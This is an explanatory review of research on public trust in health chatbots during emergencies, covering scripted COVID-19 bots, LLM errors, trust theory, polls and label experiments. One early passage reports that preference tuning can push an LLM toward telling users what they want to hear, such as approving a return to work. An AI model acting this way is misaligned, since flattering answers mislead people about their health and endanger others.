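# Chatbots as trusted information sources in public health emergencies

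## What are these agents, and what does it mean to trust one?

A chatbot, or conversational agent, is a program that answers people in ordinary language, in text or speech. Health authorities, hospitals and technology companies run chatbots that answer health questions, and during the COVID-19 pandemic several of them put one online to answer questions about symptoms, testing and quarantine. The operator is the institution or company that runs a chatbot and is responsible for its replies.

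Research on trust in chatbots covers two kinds. Most of the chatbots that researchers studied during the pandemic were scripted, meaning that people wrote or approved a set of replies and the program selected one. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use large language models (LLMs), which developers train on large amounts of text, to generate a new reply each time. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used a general-purpose LLM tool for health information or advice in the past year. A result about one kind may not hold for the other, mainly because the two make different kinds of errors.

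### Two routes to an answer

Suppose someone types "I have a fever, may I go to work?"

The simplest scripted chatbot takes the user through a decision tree, a fixed series of questions in which each answer determines the next, without trying to interpret sentences. Mass General Brigham, a US hospital system with over 80,000 employees, launched one in January 2022 to tell staff when they could return to work. *Implementation of a Web-Based Chatbot to Guide Hospital Employees* (Unlu, Pikcilingis and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team drew the hospital's written policy as a flow diagram and programmed it without artificial intelligence. The chatbot asked about symptoms, exposure, tests and dates, then calculated when the employee could return. One rule counted five days from the positive test or the first symptom, whichever came later, and allowed a return on day six. An employee with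 a fever from Monday and a positive test on Wednesday would count from Wednesday and could return the next Tuesday, if she met the other conditions. The team checked the program against a table of every combination of dates an employee might enter. A chatbot like this gives a wrong answer when the programmers have misread the policy, when the policy has since changed, or when the policy's writers didn't foresee the employee's situation.

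Other scripted chatbots let people type freely, then match each question to one they can answer. Siedlikowski, Noël and colleagues (2021), in *Chloe for COVID-19*, explain how they did this for a Canadian chatbot in 2020. They collected about 4,000 questions, and an algorithm gave each one a position in a many-dimensional space where similar questions lie close together. It then grouped the questions into 40 clusters and found the centre of each. The chatbot positioned each new question in the same way and returned the stored answer for the nearest centre. A question about doorknobs, for instance, was matched with questions about how long the virus survives on surfaces. If every centre was too far away, the chatbot offered a link to a page of frequent questions instead of an answer.

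The typical error here is a wrong match. The fever question might be matched to questions about the symptoms of COVID-19, and the user would get a true statement about something else. A later version of the Canadian chatbot gave the correct answer 82% of the time in English and 71% in French. Siedlikowski and colleagues always displayed the stored question beside the stored answer, so that a person who had asked about pets and got a reply about surfaces could see the error. This is a good guard against gross mismatches, but it probably helps less with a near miss, such as a stored answer about going to work when someone else in the household has a fever.

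An LLM writes each reply word by word instead of picking one from a stock. It computes how probable each possible next word (or piece of a word) is, given the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) traces the errors this produces to a basic cause in training. Developers train the model to continue a text plausibly rather than truthfully, and when the model lacks the answer, the most probable continuation is still fluent and sounds confident. Later training, in which developers tune the model toward replies that people prefer, can also push it toward what people want to hear, for example a yes when someone who can't afford a day off asks whether they can go to work. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) adds that the usual tests of LLMs reward guessing, as an exam does when a blank earns nothing. So the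 typical error of an LLM is an invented statement, such as a waiting period that no health authority ever set.

The fever question also omits most of what anyone would need to answer it, including the user's country, occupation and test result. An LLM can answer without these details, whereas a decision tree cannot continue. In May 2026, *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on 142 factual questions, each posed once in full and once with its key detail removed. For the incomplete questions, 34% of responses were requests for the missing detail or refusals to answer. The rest were answers, of which 52% were wrong, compared with 39% when the question was complete. Across both versions, three quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedging word such as "might", so a confident tone is weak evidence of a correct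 answer. These were quiz and exam questions, and the researchers had instructed the models to be concise, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a leading commercial model would request details such as a feverish user's workplace.

An LLM can also give outdated advice, because its training text contains old advice along with new. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) tested eight LLMs, partly on questions where the medical consensus had changed, and found that all eight relied on outdated knowledge. Users also cannot assume that a model is safe up to the date its training text ends. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found that accuracy on current recommendations declines gradually over time.

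An operator can reduce the problem by supplying the current guidance along with the question, but models still leave some of it out. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave 14 models an old clinical recommendation together with evidence from the revised guideline, for 1,709 revisions. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% of the changes but fully incorporated only 77.9% of them. Many of the lapses were minor, since 91.6% of its answers were clinically correct. The study tested guidelines for clinicians, not emergency advice to the public, but public advice such as a return-to-work rule also has thresholds and exceptions that a summary can omit.

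Scripted answers go out of date as well. For *Powering an AI Chatbot with Expert Sourcing*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2020) interviewed volunteers who wrote answers for a COVID-19 chatbot. One volunteer described checking government websites so that an old answer would not get anybody into trouble. A volunteer who finds an old answer can replace it for everyone whose question matches it, whereas an LLM has no single stored sentence to replace.

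### What an emergency changes

In a public health emergency, telephone lines are the first thing to be overwhelmed. Siedlikowski and colleagues report that Quebec's health information line received 16,840 calls on March 11, 2020, compared with about 6,000 on a typical day. *Prospective mixed-methods study evaluating the potential of a voicebot (CovBot)* describes the same trouble at Germany's roughly 400 local health authorities, which received large numbers of nearly identical questions about tests and quarantine. At Mass General Brigham, 75% of callers to the staff hotline gave up before anyone answered. After the hospital system launched a chatbot, that figure fell to 24%, and the median wait on hold fell from almost 21 minutes to 24 seconds. The chatbot wasn't responsible for all of this improvement, because COVID-19 cases in Massachusetts had peaked three days before the launch and calls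 were already falling. The hotline received 2,726 calls in the week before the launch, compared with an average of more than 4,800 a week over the five weeks before the launch. Still, the figures show that the alternative to a chatbot in an emergency is often a busy line rather than a nurse.

The facts are also unsettled, and official advice changes as they emerge. The volunteers Xiao and colleagues interviewed found it hard to say anything definite about topics such as airborne transmission while new evidence kept arriving. Authorities may also contradict each other, and *Chatbots in the fight against the COVID-19 pandemic* points out that developers then have to choose whose advice to pass on. The right answer to the fever question can differ between provinces and change from week to week.

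People are also afraid in an emergency. According to the psychology chapter of *CERC* (2014), the Crisis and Emergency Risk Communication manual of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, frightened people take in fewer facts at once, miss nuances, hold on to what they already believe, and look for confirmation before they act. They tend to accept the first message they receive and judge later ones against it, and they may prefer a familiar source to an unfamiliar one whether or not it is accurate. A chatbot already on someone's phone is both quick and familiar, but it may still be wrong.

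The introduction to *CERC* (2018), CDC's manual for people who speak for an organisation in an emergency, gives six principles: be first, be right, be credible, express empathy, promote action and show respect. CDC says that accuracy establishes credibility, and that being accurate includes saying what nobody knows yet and what officials are doing to find out. It also says that putting people's fears into words builds trust, and that giving them something useful to do calms them. The psychology chapter warns against sounding confident while uncertain, because this may win trust at first and then backfire, and because an over-reassured public stops taking precautions. The mistakes CDC lists include releasing information late, sending mixed messages from several experts, being paternalistic and failing to counter rumours in time. This advice is for human spokespeople, and whether it applies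 to chatbots is an open question. A chatbot can easily be fast and sound sympathetic, but being right about a rule that changed yesterday is much harder.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The most widely used definition of trust comes from research on workplaces. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define it as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something that matters to oneself, whether or not one can monitor or control them. The fever question fits this definition. A nurse who follows a chatbot's advice may infect her patients by going to work or lose pay by staying at home, and she cannot easily check the advice. Trust in this sense is the willingness to take the risk, which is separate from actually taking it. It also differs from finding someone predictable, since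 a colleague can be predictably selfish.

According to Mayer and colleagues, people decide whether to trust another party by judging its ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence in a particular domain, so a chatbot may deserve trust on how to bring down a fever but not on local quarantine rules. Benevolence is the belief that the other party wants to do one good, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is the belief that it keeps to principles one finds acceptable. People can rate the same party high on one of these and low on another. The nurse may think the hospital's chatbot knows the policy perfectly but suspect that her short-staffed employer wants her back on the ward too soon. People also differ in their general propensity to trust, which matters most before they know anything about the other party.

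This is hard to apply to a chatbot because Mayer and colleagues meant their definition for a party that the truster perceives as acting with volition, and few people would say that of a decision tree. The nurse's suspicion is really about her employer. When a researcher asks people to rate a chatbot's benevolence, it isn't obvious whether they are rating the program or its operator, and they may not know themselves. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, avoid this problem by translating the three judgments into terms that suit a machine: its performance (what it does), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers built it).

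Lee and See also distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour (in this case, acting on the advice), and from trustworthiness, which is what the machine can actually do. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it, because time, effort and a person's confidence in her own judgment also affect what she does. A nurse who cannot get through to the hotline may follow a chatbot that she doesn't much trust, and another who trusts it fully may stay at home because her manager told her to. A questionnaire can therefore measure trust, but measuring reliance requires observing what people do, and finding out whether the chatbot deserved either requires checking its answers.

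Over-trust is more trust than the machine's reliability warrants. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew kept trusting its navigation system after it failed and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Distrust is the opposite fault, and they cite paper mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of their benefit. Calibrated trust rises and falls with the adviser's reliability.

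### What a chatbot may disclose

Operators can try to influence trust through what a chatbot tells people about itself, and the word "disclosure" covers three ways of doing this. In self-disclosure, the chatbot talks about itself as if it were a person with experiences, opinions or feelings: "I was worried too when the first cases came in." In identity disclosure, it tells users that it is a machine: "I am an automated assistant, and no nurse is reading this." In limits disclosure, it tells them what it may get wrong, does not know or should not be used for: "I may not have this week's isolation rules, so check with your employer before you go in."

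One reply can contain all three, though the first partly conflicts with the second. Only a limits disclosure helps the user judge when to doubt an answer, and a vague one helps very little. Zhou and colleagues take their title from the brief warning that LLM products commonly carry, that AI can make mistakes. That warning applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't help anyone pick out the bad ones.

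### A hundred questions

Suppose a chatbot answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly. Anna follows every answer, so she accepts 10 wrong ones. Ben has read that chatbots make mistakes but doesn't know which answers to doubt, so he follows 70 chosen at random. On average, he accepts 7 wrong answers and rejects 27 right ones. Carla checks any answer that depends on a date or a local rule. She rejects 10 answers, 8 of which are wrong, so she accepts only 2 wrong answers.

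| User | Answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Right answers rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Ben | 70 | 7 | 27 |
| Carla | 90 | 2 | 2 |

Ben trusts the chatbot less than Anna does, and the difference would show up in a survey. But of the 70 answers he follows, 63 (90%) are right, the same share as for Anna, so his lower trust has not made him better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Carla follows more answers than Ben and still does better on both counts.

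Even though a wrong answer can do great harm in an epidemic, following a random 70 answers, as Ben does, is never better than both following all of them and following none. He avoids 3 wrong answers but also rejects 27 right ones, so he does better than Anna only if following a wrong answer is more than nine times as bad as rejecting a right one. In that case, following any answer blindly is worse on average than rejecting it, so he should follow none. If following a wrong answer is less than nine times as bad, he should follow them all.

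Carla's trust differs between what the machine does well and what it does badly, which is close to what Lee and See call functional specificity. They also describe temporal specificity, in which trust changes as the machine's capability changes from moment to moment. She would need that too in an emergency, because a chatbot that gave the correct isolation rule on Monday may give the same answer on Thursday, after the health authority has changed the rule.

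## Do people trust chatbots for health information in a crisis?

During the COVID-19 pandemic, people who tried a chatbot seem to have trusted it about as much as a web search, or slightly more. The evidence is thin because few researchers asked and few people used these chatbots. Much more is known about trust in today's LLMs, but that evidence comes from polls taken outside a crisis.

### Jennifer

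Jennifer, the chatbot whose volunteers Xiao and colleagues interviewed, went online on March 8, 2020, three days before the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic. Over six months, its founders recruited 159 scientists and other professionals from 141 institutions through open calls on social media and in scientific networks.

Several people worked on each reply. A curator, often a biologist or health professional, researched a question that Jennifer had failed to answer and wrote a reply with a link to the evidence. A helper checked the reply, made it easier to read and wrote other ways of asking the question so that the software would learn to recognise it. A tester then asked Jennifer the question in several wordings, and an administrator did a final check. The team required at least one medical expert to verify each reply. It also told writers to say what was uncertain and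 to acknowledge that the reader might be anxious.

By the end of August the team had produced more than 10,000 question-and-answer pairs. Over the same period Jennifer held 1,252 conversations, or about seven a day, and answered 76% of the 2,982 questions people asked. Many of the pairs were rewordings, but this was still a lot of expert labour for a small audience. One administrator put in about 20 hours a week through the spring.

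In early 2021, Xiao and colleagues tested whether the chatbot Jennifer helped people find correct information and whether they trusted it. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and 77 passed the checks. Each participant did two tasks in random order, one with Jennifer and one with a search engine of their choice, which for 75 of them was Google. Each task had five multiple-choice questions about COVID-19, a ten-minute limit and a bonus for getting all five right. The researchers chose hard questions by testing 80 on another group and keeping 18 that people answered correctly from their own knowledge only 20% of the time, on average.

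Participants answered 69% of the questions correctly with Jennifer and 52% with a search engine. On a five-point trust scale, they rated Jennifer 3.88 and the search engine 3.64, a small difference of about a third of a standard deviation. They found the two about equally easy to use and understand, although 15 participants complained that Jennifer had not fully understood their questions.

People trusted the more accurate source slightly more, which is encouraging, but the test was an easy one. Experts had already spent months working on Jennifer. The researchers left out questions about vaccines because the facts were changing too fast, but questions like these matter most in an emergency. The participants also viewed chatbots favorably from the start. About 60% used one at least weekly, and before the test they rated chatbots in general 3.83 out of 5 for trustworthiness. They risked only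 a bonus, so the test barely measured trust as Mayer and colleagues define it.

The reason for Jennifer's small advantage is also unclear. Some participants said they trusted it because it linked to reliable sources, and one because it behaved like a best friend. The experiment compared a whole chatbot with a whole search engine, so it cannot separate these explanations.

### What people typed to VIRA

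Researchers can also study trust by looking for it in what users write. VIRA, the Vaccine Information Resource Assistant, was a chatbot from Johns Hopkins University and IBM that answered questions about COVID-19 vaccines. It matched a user's message to one of a list of known concerns and returned a reply that experts had prepared. For instance, it might reply to a question about side effects that severe ones are very rare, as with other vaccines.

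*VIRATrustData* (Friedman, Sedoc and colleagues, 2022) drew on about 8,000 real conversations with the vaccine chatbot VIRA, taking at most one user message from each. Seven crowd workers read each message together with the chatbot's preceding one and rated the user's trust as high, low or hard to tell. If trust was low, they also judged whether the user distrusted the chatbot, or the vaccine and the institutions behind it. The researchers kept 3,025 messages on which the workers agreed well enough.

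| Label | Share of messages | Typical message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 62% | A question about wearing masks indoors |
| Distrust of the vaccine or institutions | 25% | A claim that governments use the vaccine to control people |
| High trust | 12% | A question about which vaccine would suit the user best |
| Distrust of the chatbot | 1% | An accusation that the chatbot spreads misinformation |

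For every message to VIRA that attacked the chatbot, about 25 expressed distrust of the vaccine or of institutions.

The 1% probably underestimates how many users distrusted VIRA. Friedman and colleagues excluded every conversation that contained profanity, which probably removed some users who were angry with the chatbot. They also used only one message per conversation, so they would have missed many users who lost patience later. And people who distrust chatbots altogether are unlikely to open one. The 12% does not measure trust in VIRA either, because almost all of it was trust in the vaccine. The neutral messages are even less informative, since someone who asks about masks may intend to follow VIRA's advice or may just be curious what it will say.

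If software could spot distrust as it arose, an operator could change the reply or bring in a person. Friedman and colleagues trained three programs to do this, using 1,816 of the messages, and tested them on another 908. The best one, which had already been trained on 97 million tweets about COVID-19, labelled 90% of the test messages correctly. It identified 88% of the messages showing distrust of the vaccine or institutions but only 31% of those showing distrust of the chatbot.

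The main problem was that only 1% of messages expressed distrust in the chatbot, so the programs had about 18 examples to learn from and the test contained about nine. The 31% therefore means roughly three messages out of nine, averaged over several runs, and a different sample might have given a quite different figure. A person would easily recognise most of these messages, since they usually address the chatbot directly ("who pays you?").

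Distrust of the vaccine is common enough for the programs to learn from, but it can depend on tone. "Isn't the vaccine unsafe because of side effects?" suggests distrust, but all three programs also mistook some neutral questions, like "Are there side effects", for distrust. Even the crowd workers agreed only moderately about whether a message showed trust, scoring 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

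### How few studies asked

Most studies of pandemic chatbots did not examine trust. *User Experience of COVID-19 Chatbots* (White, Martin and White, 2022) searched the literature in June 2021 and found 517 papers. Only 10 reported anything relevant about users' experience, and 4 of those explicitly covered trust.

Three of the four papers suggest that who runs a chatbot affects whether people trust it. In an experiment with a screening hotline, people's view of the chatbot's ability mattered most, and that view depended partly on their trust in its provider. Users of a hospital's screening chatbot were suspicious when it wasn't clearly branded as the hospital's. In Thailand, users of a government chatbot called COVID-19 Preventable wanted its screens to show that it represented the public health authorities. The fourth paper was about self-disclosure, and White and colleagues describe its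 effects on engagement and warmth rather than trust.

The review also cites a Saudi survey in which 84% of respondents were willing to use a health chatbot in future, but only 24% had ever done so. In *Use of Health Care Chatbots Among Young People in China*, Shan, Ji and colleagues (2022) surveyed 413 students at one Chinese university during the Omicron wave of January 2022. Only 9 named chatbots as their main source of health information about COVID-19, compared with 261 who named the internet. Yet all the students reported a positive experience when the researchers had them try several health chatbots. They were language students, most of them women, and the questionnaire measured satisfaction rather than trust. Still, the study shows that people can like a chatbot well enough when given one to try, but otherwise not think of using one.

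The evidence gap is wider for Africa. Phiri and Munoriyarwa (2023), in *Health Chatbots in Africa*, found 12 relevant studies from 2017 to 2022, half of them about South Africa. They concluded that trust strongly influences whether people start using a chatbot, but that there was too little data to show whether the chatbots worked. They also found few chatbots that used African languages. People who cannot question a chatbot in their own language have little chance to form an opinion of it.

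### Two public failures

In October 2021, Singapore's Ministry of Health disabled Ask Jamie, a scripted chatbot on its website, after people shared its mismatched replies to questions about COVID-19, *The Straits Times* reported. When one user asked what to do about a daughter who had tested positive, Ask Jamie replied with advice on safe sex. The software had probably matched the words "tested positive" to a stored question about sexually transmitted infections.

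In April 2024, WHO launched S.A.R.A.H., an animated health assistant that gave tips on diet, smoking and other topics in eight languages. It ran on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already old. Will Douglas Heaven reported in *MIT Technology Review* that year that S.A.R.A.H. had made up names and addresses of clinics in San Francisco. WHO had warned on its website that the answers might not always be accurate.

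It is hard to know how much trust either operator lost without surveys from before and after, but the two errors probably affect trust differently. Anyone can see that advice on condoms does not answer a question about a child with COVID-19, so a failure like Ask Jamie's seldom misleads users, though they lose some trust in the operator. Users can't tell an invented clinic from a real one by reading the answer, so they may go on trusting the chatbot until one of them tries to go there.

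### The chatbots people use now

Today people mostly take health questions to general-purpose LLMs that no health authority runs, or read the AI summaries above search results. Several polls from late 2025 and 2026 measured how many people do this and whether they trust the answers.

Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 UK adults in December 2025 for *Large Language Models in the UK*. For health information, 67% trusted LLMs at least somewhat, including 18% who trusted them very much. The share who trusted them at least somewhat ranged from 63% to 71% for elections, legal matters, climate change and public services, but was only 38% for personal relationships. On health, people trusted LLMs less than experts, online search, or friends and family, but more than newspapers, television or social media. Older people were somewhat more likely than younger people to trust LLMs on health, even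 though younger people used LLMs more for every purpose in the survey.

The health research organisation KFF (2026) polled 1,343 US adults in February and March 2026 and found that 32% had used AI for health in the past year, as mentioned earlier. Among those who had used it for physical health, 69% trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to give reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who had not. While 92% of users were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers, only 19% were very satisfied.

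In *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, Raynes and Maese report a poll by Gallup and the non-profit group West Health in which 25% of US adults had used AI for health information. Of those who had done so in the past 30 days, 33% trusted it, 34% distrusted it and 33% neither trusted nor distrusted it. Only 4% trusted it strongly.

The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,111 US adults in October 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *US adults still turn to providers for accurate health information*, 22% got health information from chatbots at least sometimes, compared with 85% from doctors and other providers. Healthcare Dive adds that only 18% rated the chatbots as extremely or very accurate, while nearly half found them very convenient.

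In the smallest and oldest survey, Yun and Bickmore (2025) questioned 297 online crowd workers, of whom 291 looked for health information with search engines and only 63 with LLM chatbots. Participants trusted the different online sources about equally. Of the 63 chatbot users, 30 had followed the advice and 12 had checked it against another source, and both shares were lower than for search engines or health websites. Yun and Bickmore interpret the lower share who followed the advice as a sign of caution, but the lower share who checked it suggests less caution. With only 63 chatbot users, each share could easily be off by ten percentage points.

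| Survey | When and whom | Used AI for health | Trusted it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enock and Margetts | December 2025, 2,002 UK adults | Not asked (93% had used an LLM for any purpose) | 67% of all respondents, at least somewhat |
| KFF | February–March 2026, 1,343 US adults | 32% in the past year | 69% of users and 18% of non-users, a great deal or a fair amount |
| Raynes and Maese | October–December 2025, over 5,500 US adults | 25% | 33% of recent users |
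| Fierce Healthcare and Healthcare Dive, on Pew's poll | October 2025, 5,111 US adults | 22% at least sometimes | 18% rated it extremely or very accurate |
| Yun and Bickmore | Published March 2025, 297 crowd workers | 21% | About as much as other online sources |

### Why the figures differ

Much of the disagreement between the polls comes from their questions. Among people who use AI for health, 69% trusted it in KFF's poll and 33% did in Gallup's. Gallup offered a neutral answer, which a third of users chose, while KFF's published figures have no neutral group. The polls found similar shares of doubtful users, with 34% of Gallup's distrusting AI and 31% of KFF's not saying they trusted it. It seems that about a third of users are doubtful, another third would say they trust AI if pressed, and the last third say so even when they can answer neutrally.

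Estimates of use also depend on how the question is worded. In May 2026, KFF asked 2,480 US adults how often, if at all, they used AI for health information. Of these, 41% answered "never", leaving 59% who used it at least occasionally. When KFF asked about the past year a few months earlier, the figure was 32%. Use is growing, but too slowly to explain that gap. On the "how often" question, the share using AI for health at least monthly rose from 17% in June 2024 to 29% in May 2026. Some people who now answer "occasionally" may be thinking of a single question or a summary in their search results.

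People who used chatbots for health also gave them modest marks for accuracy but much higher ones for helpfulness in Pew Research Center's polling. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) reports that, in June 2026, 47% of these users considered the information extremely or very helpful, and another 48% considered it somewhat helpful. A person can find an answer helpful, for instance because it tells her what to ask the doctor, without being sure that it is right.

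Poll results also depend on who was asked. Users trust chatbots far more than non-users do, so a sample made up largely of users makes the public look more trusting than it is. In KFF's first poll, 29% of adults had used AI for physical health. Of these, 69% trusted chatbots, compared with 18% of everyone else, which works out to about 33% of all adults, half the British figure.

Enock and Margetts recruited their sample through Prolific, a website whose members volunteer for online studies, and they acknowledge that their respondents are likely to be more comfortable online than most people. About 68% of the sample used LLMs weekly, compared with 35% in an Ipsos poll for the BBC that they cite. The odds of trusting LLMs on health were 3.6 times as high for weekly users as for the rest. These figures are consistent with roughly 76% of weekly users and 47% of the others trusting LLMs on health.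 If 35% of the sample had been weekly users instead of 68%, the overall figure would drop from 67% to about 57%. Even after this rough correction, trust is still well above the American level. Some of the remaining gap may be real, and some may arise because trusting something "somewhat" is a weaker claim than trusting it "a fair amount".

None of these surveys can tell whether use breeds trust or trust leads to use. Probably both happen.

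### The 14 million who skipped a visit

The West Health-Gallup poll also asked respondents whether, at any time in the past 30 days, AI-generated information had led them not to see a provider they otherwise would have seen (*Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*). Among recent users, 14% said yes, which the pollsters project to about 14 million US adults.

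It is hard to see how the pollsters arrived at 14 million people skipping visits. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI Before, After, and Sometimes Instead of, Seeing a Doctor* (2026) equates the 25% of adults who have used AI for health with 66 million people, and 14% of 66 million is about 9 million. To reach 14 million, the pollsters must have started from about 100 million recent users, or 38% of adults. The sample does suggest a larger group, since 2,407 of the 5,660 respondents (43%) answered the question about skipped visits. But the number of people who used AI for health last month cannot exceed the number who have ever done so. Swenson and Sanders (2026), in *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance*, apply the 25% to the past 30 days, which would not remove the mismatch. The later questions may have prompted people to count the AI summaries in their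 search results, which 55% reported using. The pollsters do not explain the mismatch, so "somewhere around 10 million" is a safer estimate.

West Health also states that 84% of recent users still saw a provider. That figure appears to be the share who answered no to the same question, and someone who was healthy all month would also answer no. Skipping a visit is also not always harmful, since some users had minor complaints that would have passed anyway, and "stay at home" may be the right advice in an epidemic. The poll cannot distinguish these people from those who needed a doctor.

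### From calm times to an outbreak

None of these pollsters asked about an outbreak, and there are several reasons to expect people to behave differently in one.

First, doctors become harder to reach in a crisis. In KFF's first poll, 58% of those who had used AI for physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider, who could correct a bad answer. Among all who used AI for health, 18% said a major reason was that they lacked a regular provider or couldn't get an appointment, rising to 38% among those under 30. When hotlines jam and clinics stop routine visits, many more people will be in that position. They may then rely on a chatbot more without trusting it more. Enock and Margetts make a similar point about ordinary life, where people may choose a convenient source they trust enough over a better one that is hard to reach.

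In a crisis, people would also ask about different things. Gallup's recent users most often asked about nutrition or exercise (59%) and physical symptoms (58%). Many such questions have settled medical answers that appear often in an LLM's training text. Users who find these answers satisfactory may extend the same trust to answers about a virus that appeared last month, about which the model has much less information. They may instead become warier because more is at stake, and the surveys can't be used to tell which would happen.

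Politics also affects trust. Questions about lab results are seldom politically divisive, but a quarter of the messages in the VIRA corpus expressed distrust of the vaccine or of institutions. People who distrust official advice in an outbreak may also distrust a chatbot that repeats it, even if they were happy to take its advice on diet.

Chatbot use during the pandemic is a poor guide to how many people would turn to one in the next emergency, because scripted chatbots such as Jennifer were new and people had to find them first. In a May 2026 poll, 20% of US adults said they used AI for health information at least once a week, and 44% were not confident that they could tell true from false in the health information AI gives them.

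## Is the same advice trusted less when it comes from a machine?

In most experiments that change only the stated source of health advice, people trust the advice somewhat less when they believe it comes from a machine. But nearly all of these experiments compare the machine with a doctor, nurse or scientist, and people who consult a chatbot in an epidemic often can't reach any of these experts.

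### One conversation, two labels

The experiment closest to a real emergency took place in April 2020. Dennis, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *User reactions to COVID-19 screening chatbots from reputable providers*, showed 371 people a two-and-a-half-minute video of a text chat. In it, a user with possible COVID-19 symptoms answered screening questions from an adviser called Robin, who then recommended what to do next. The symptoms were mild in one version and severe in the other. Participants were randomly assigned to read that Robin was either a chatbot or a human agent. All of them read that the CDC ran the hotline, which the researchers later admitted was untrue.

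Participants rated Robin's ability, integrity and benevolence on seven-point scales. They also rated how much they trusted Robin, how persuasive and satisfying they found the session, and how likely they would be to use the hotline and follow its advice. The chatbot label lowered the ratings for ability and integrity by about 0.4 points each and for benevolence by about 0.6. Benevolence probably fell most because few people think software wishes them well.

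The two labels differed in credentials as well as in whether the screener was human. Dennis and colleagues described the human, Robin, as a qualified staff member trained for this job, but the chatbot only as "a piece of software that conducts conversations". They did not tell participants whether anyone had tested the software on screening. The missing credentials may therefore explain part of the drop in perceived ability, and a label such as "software tested on CDC's screening questions" might have made the drop smaller.

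### From trust in CDC to following the advice

Participants who trusted CDC more also rated Robin as more able. Trust in CDC predicted these ratings better than the label did, accounting for about 12% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained, compared with 4% for the label. Participants who rated Robin as more able were more willing to follow the advice. Ability was by far the best predictor of this willingness, and integrity and benevolence added almost nothing. Dennis and colleagues' coefficients imply that perceived ability accounted for a little under half of the link between trust in CDC and willingness to follow the advice. Most of the rest was direct, so among people who thought Robin equally able, those who trusted CDC more were still more willing to follow the advice.

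However, the researchers randomly assigned the labels and symptoms but only measured trust in CDC and perceived ability. A participant in a generous mood may have rated CDC, Robin and the advice all highly. It is plausible that the provider affects perceived ability, which in turn affects compliance, but the experiment doesn't establish this chain.

Dennis and colleagues conclude that when ability is the same, users view chatbots no differently from human agents, or more positively. This is easy to misread as a finding that the label did no harm. It compares people who gave the two Robins the same marks, but the chatbot label had already lowered those marks. To get the whole effect on trust, one has to add the losses back in:

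| How the chatbot label affected trust | Change in points (seven-point scale) |
| --- | --- |
| Directly, with all other ratings equal | +0.02 |
| Through lower perceived ability | −0.24 |
| Through lower perceived integrity | −0.15 |
| Through lower perceived benevolence | −0.04 |
| Total | about −0.4 |

By the same calculation, willingness to follow the advice falls by 0.1 to 0.3 points, depending on how one combines the mild and severe cases.

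The "more positively" part of the conclusion is also doubtful. Suppose a typical participant rates the human Robin 6 for ability and the chatbot 5.6. Someone who gives the chatbot a 6 then likes chatbots more than most people do, while someone who gives the human a 6 is typical. Researchers who compare these two participants are comparing a chatbot enthusiast with an average person, and the enthusiast will naturally be keener to use the hotline.

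Still, the result suggests that operators could probably remove much of the penalty by convincing people that a chatbot is as competent as a trained agent. Dennis and colleagues recommend a publicity campaign to do this. The campaign would be honest only if the chatbot really were as competent. The experiment ensured that by using identical videos, but a chatbot in actual use may be less competent than a trained agent.

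### Adding a doctor does not help

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports a similar test with text from an LLM. Participants read four short exchanges about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. GPT-3.5 had drafted the answers, and a physician had edited and checked them. The researchers told one group that the answers came from a doctor, another that they came from an AI chatbot, and another, accurately, that they came from a doctor working with AI.

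In the first study, with 1,050 people of about 60 nationalities, those who read the AI label rated the advice 0.28 standard deviations less reliable and 0.27 less empathetic than those who read the doctor label. These differences are small. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who read "doctor" would give the higher reliability rating about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference. Participants found the advice equally easy to understand under every label, so the AI label didn't lower every rating.

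The joint label did no better than AI alone. AI's involvement seems to make people doubt the doctor. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* reports a similar effect. In that experiment, 1,276 adults rated a doctor as less competent, less trustworthy and less empathetic if the description mentioned AI, even only for administrative work. The wording may matter, since Reis and colleagues cite another study in which people trusted a human-AI team more after an assurance that humans would keep the final decision.

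The second study, with 1,230 people representative of the UK by age, gender and ethnicity, repeated these results. Participants were also less willing to follow the advice when the label included AI, by at least 0.31 standard deviations. At the end they could save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the answers. About as many did so after the AI label (18.5%) as after the doctor label (19.3%), and 22.9% did so after the joint label. Saving a link takes little effort and may show only curiosity, but it was the study's only measure of behaviour. It suggests that people may try a chatbot even if they rate its advice lower.

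### A professor against a chatbot

In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues found that people trusted a scientist more than a chatbot that gave the same information. In February 2024 they showed 1,059 German adults information about nanoparticles in sunscreen, either from a chatbot called ChatAI or from a scientist called Prof. Dr. J. Schmidt. Participants rated the professor's trustworthiness at 5.64 out of 7 and the chatbot's at 5.11. They also found the information more credible when it came from the professor (5.38 against 4.96) and considered the professor more objective. The researchers had predicted the opposite, reasoning that people suspect scientists of bias and see machines as neutral.

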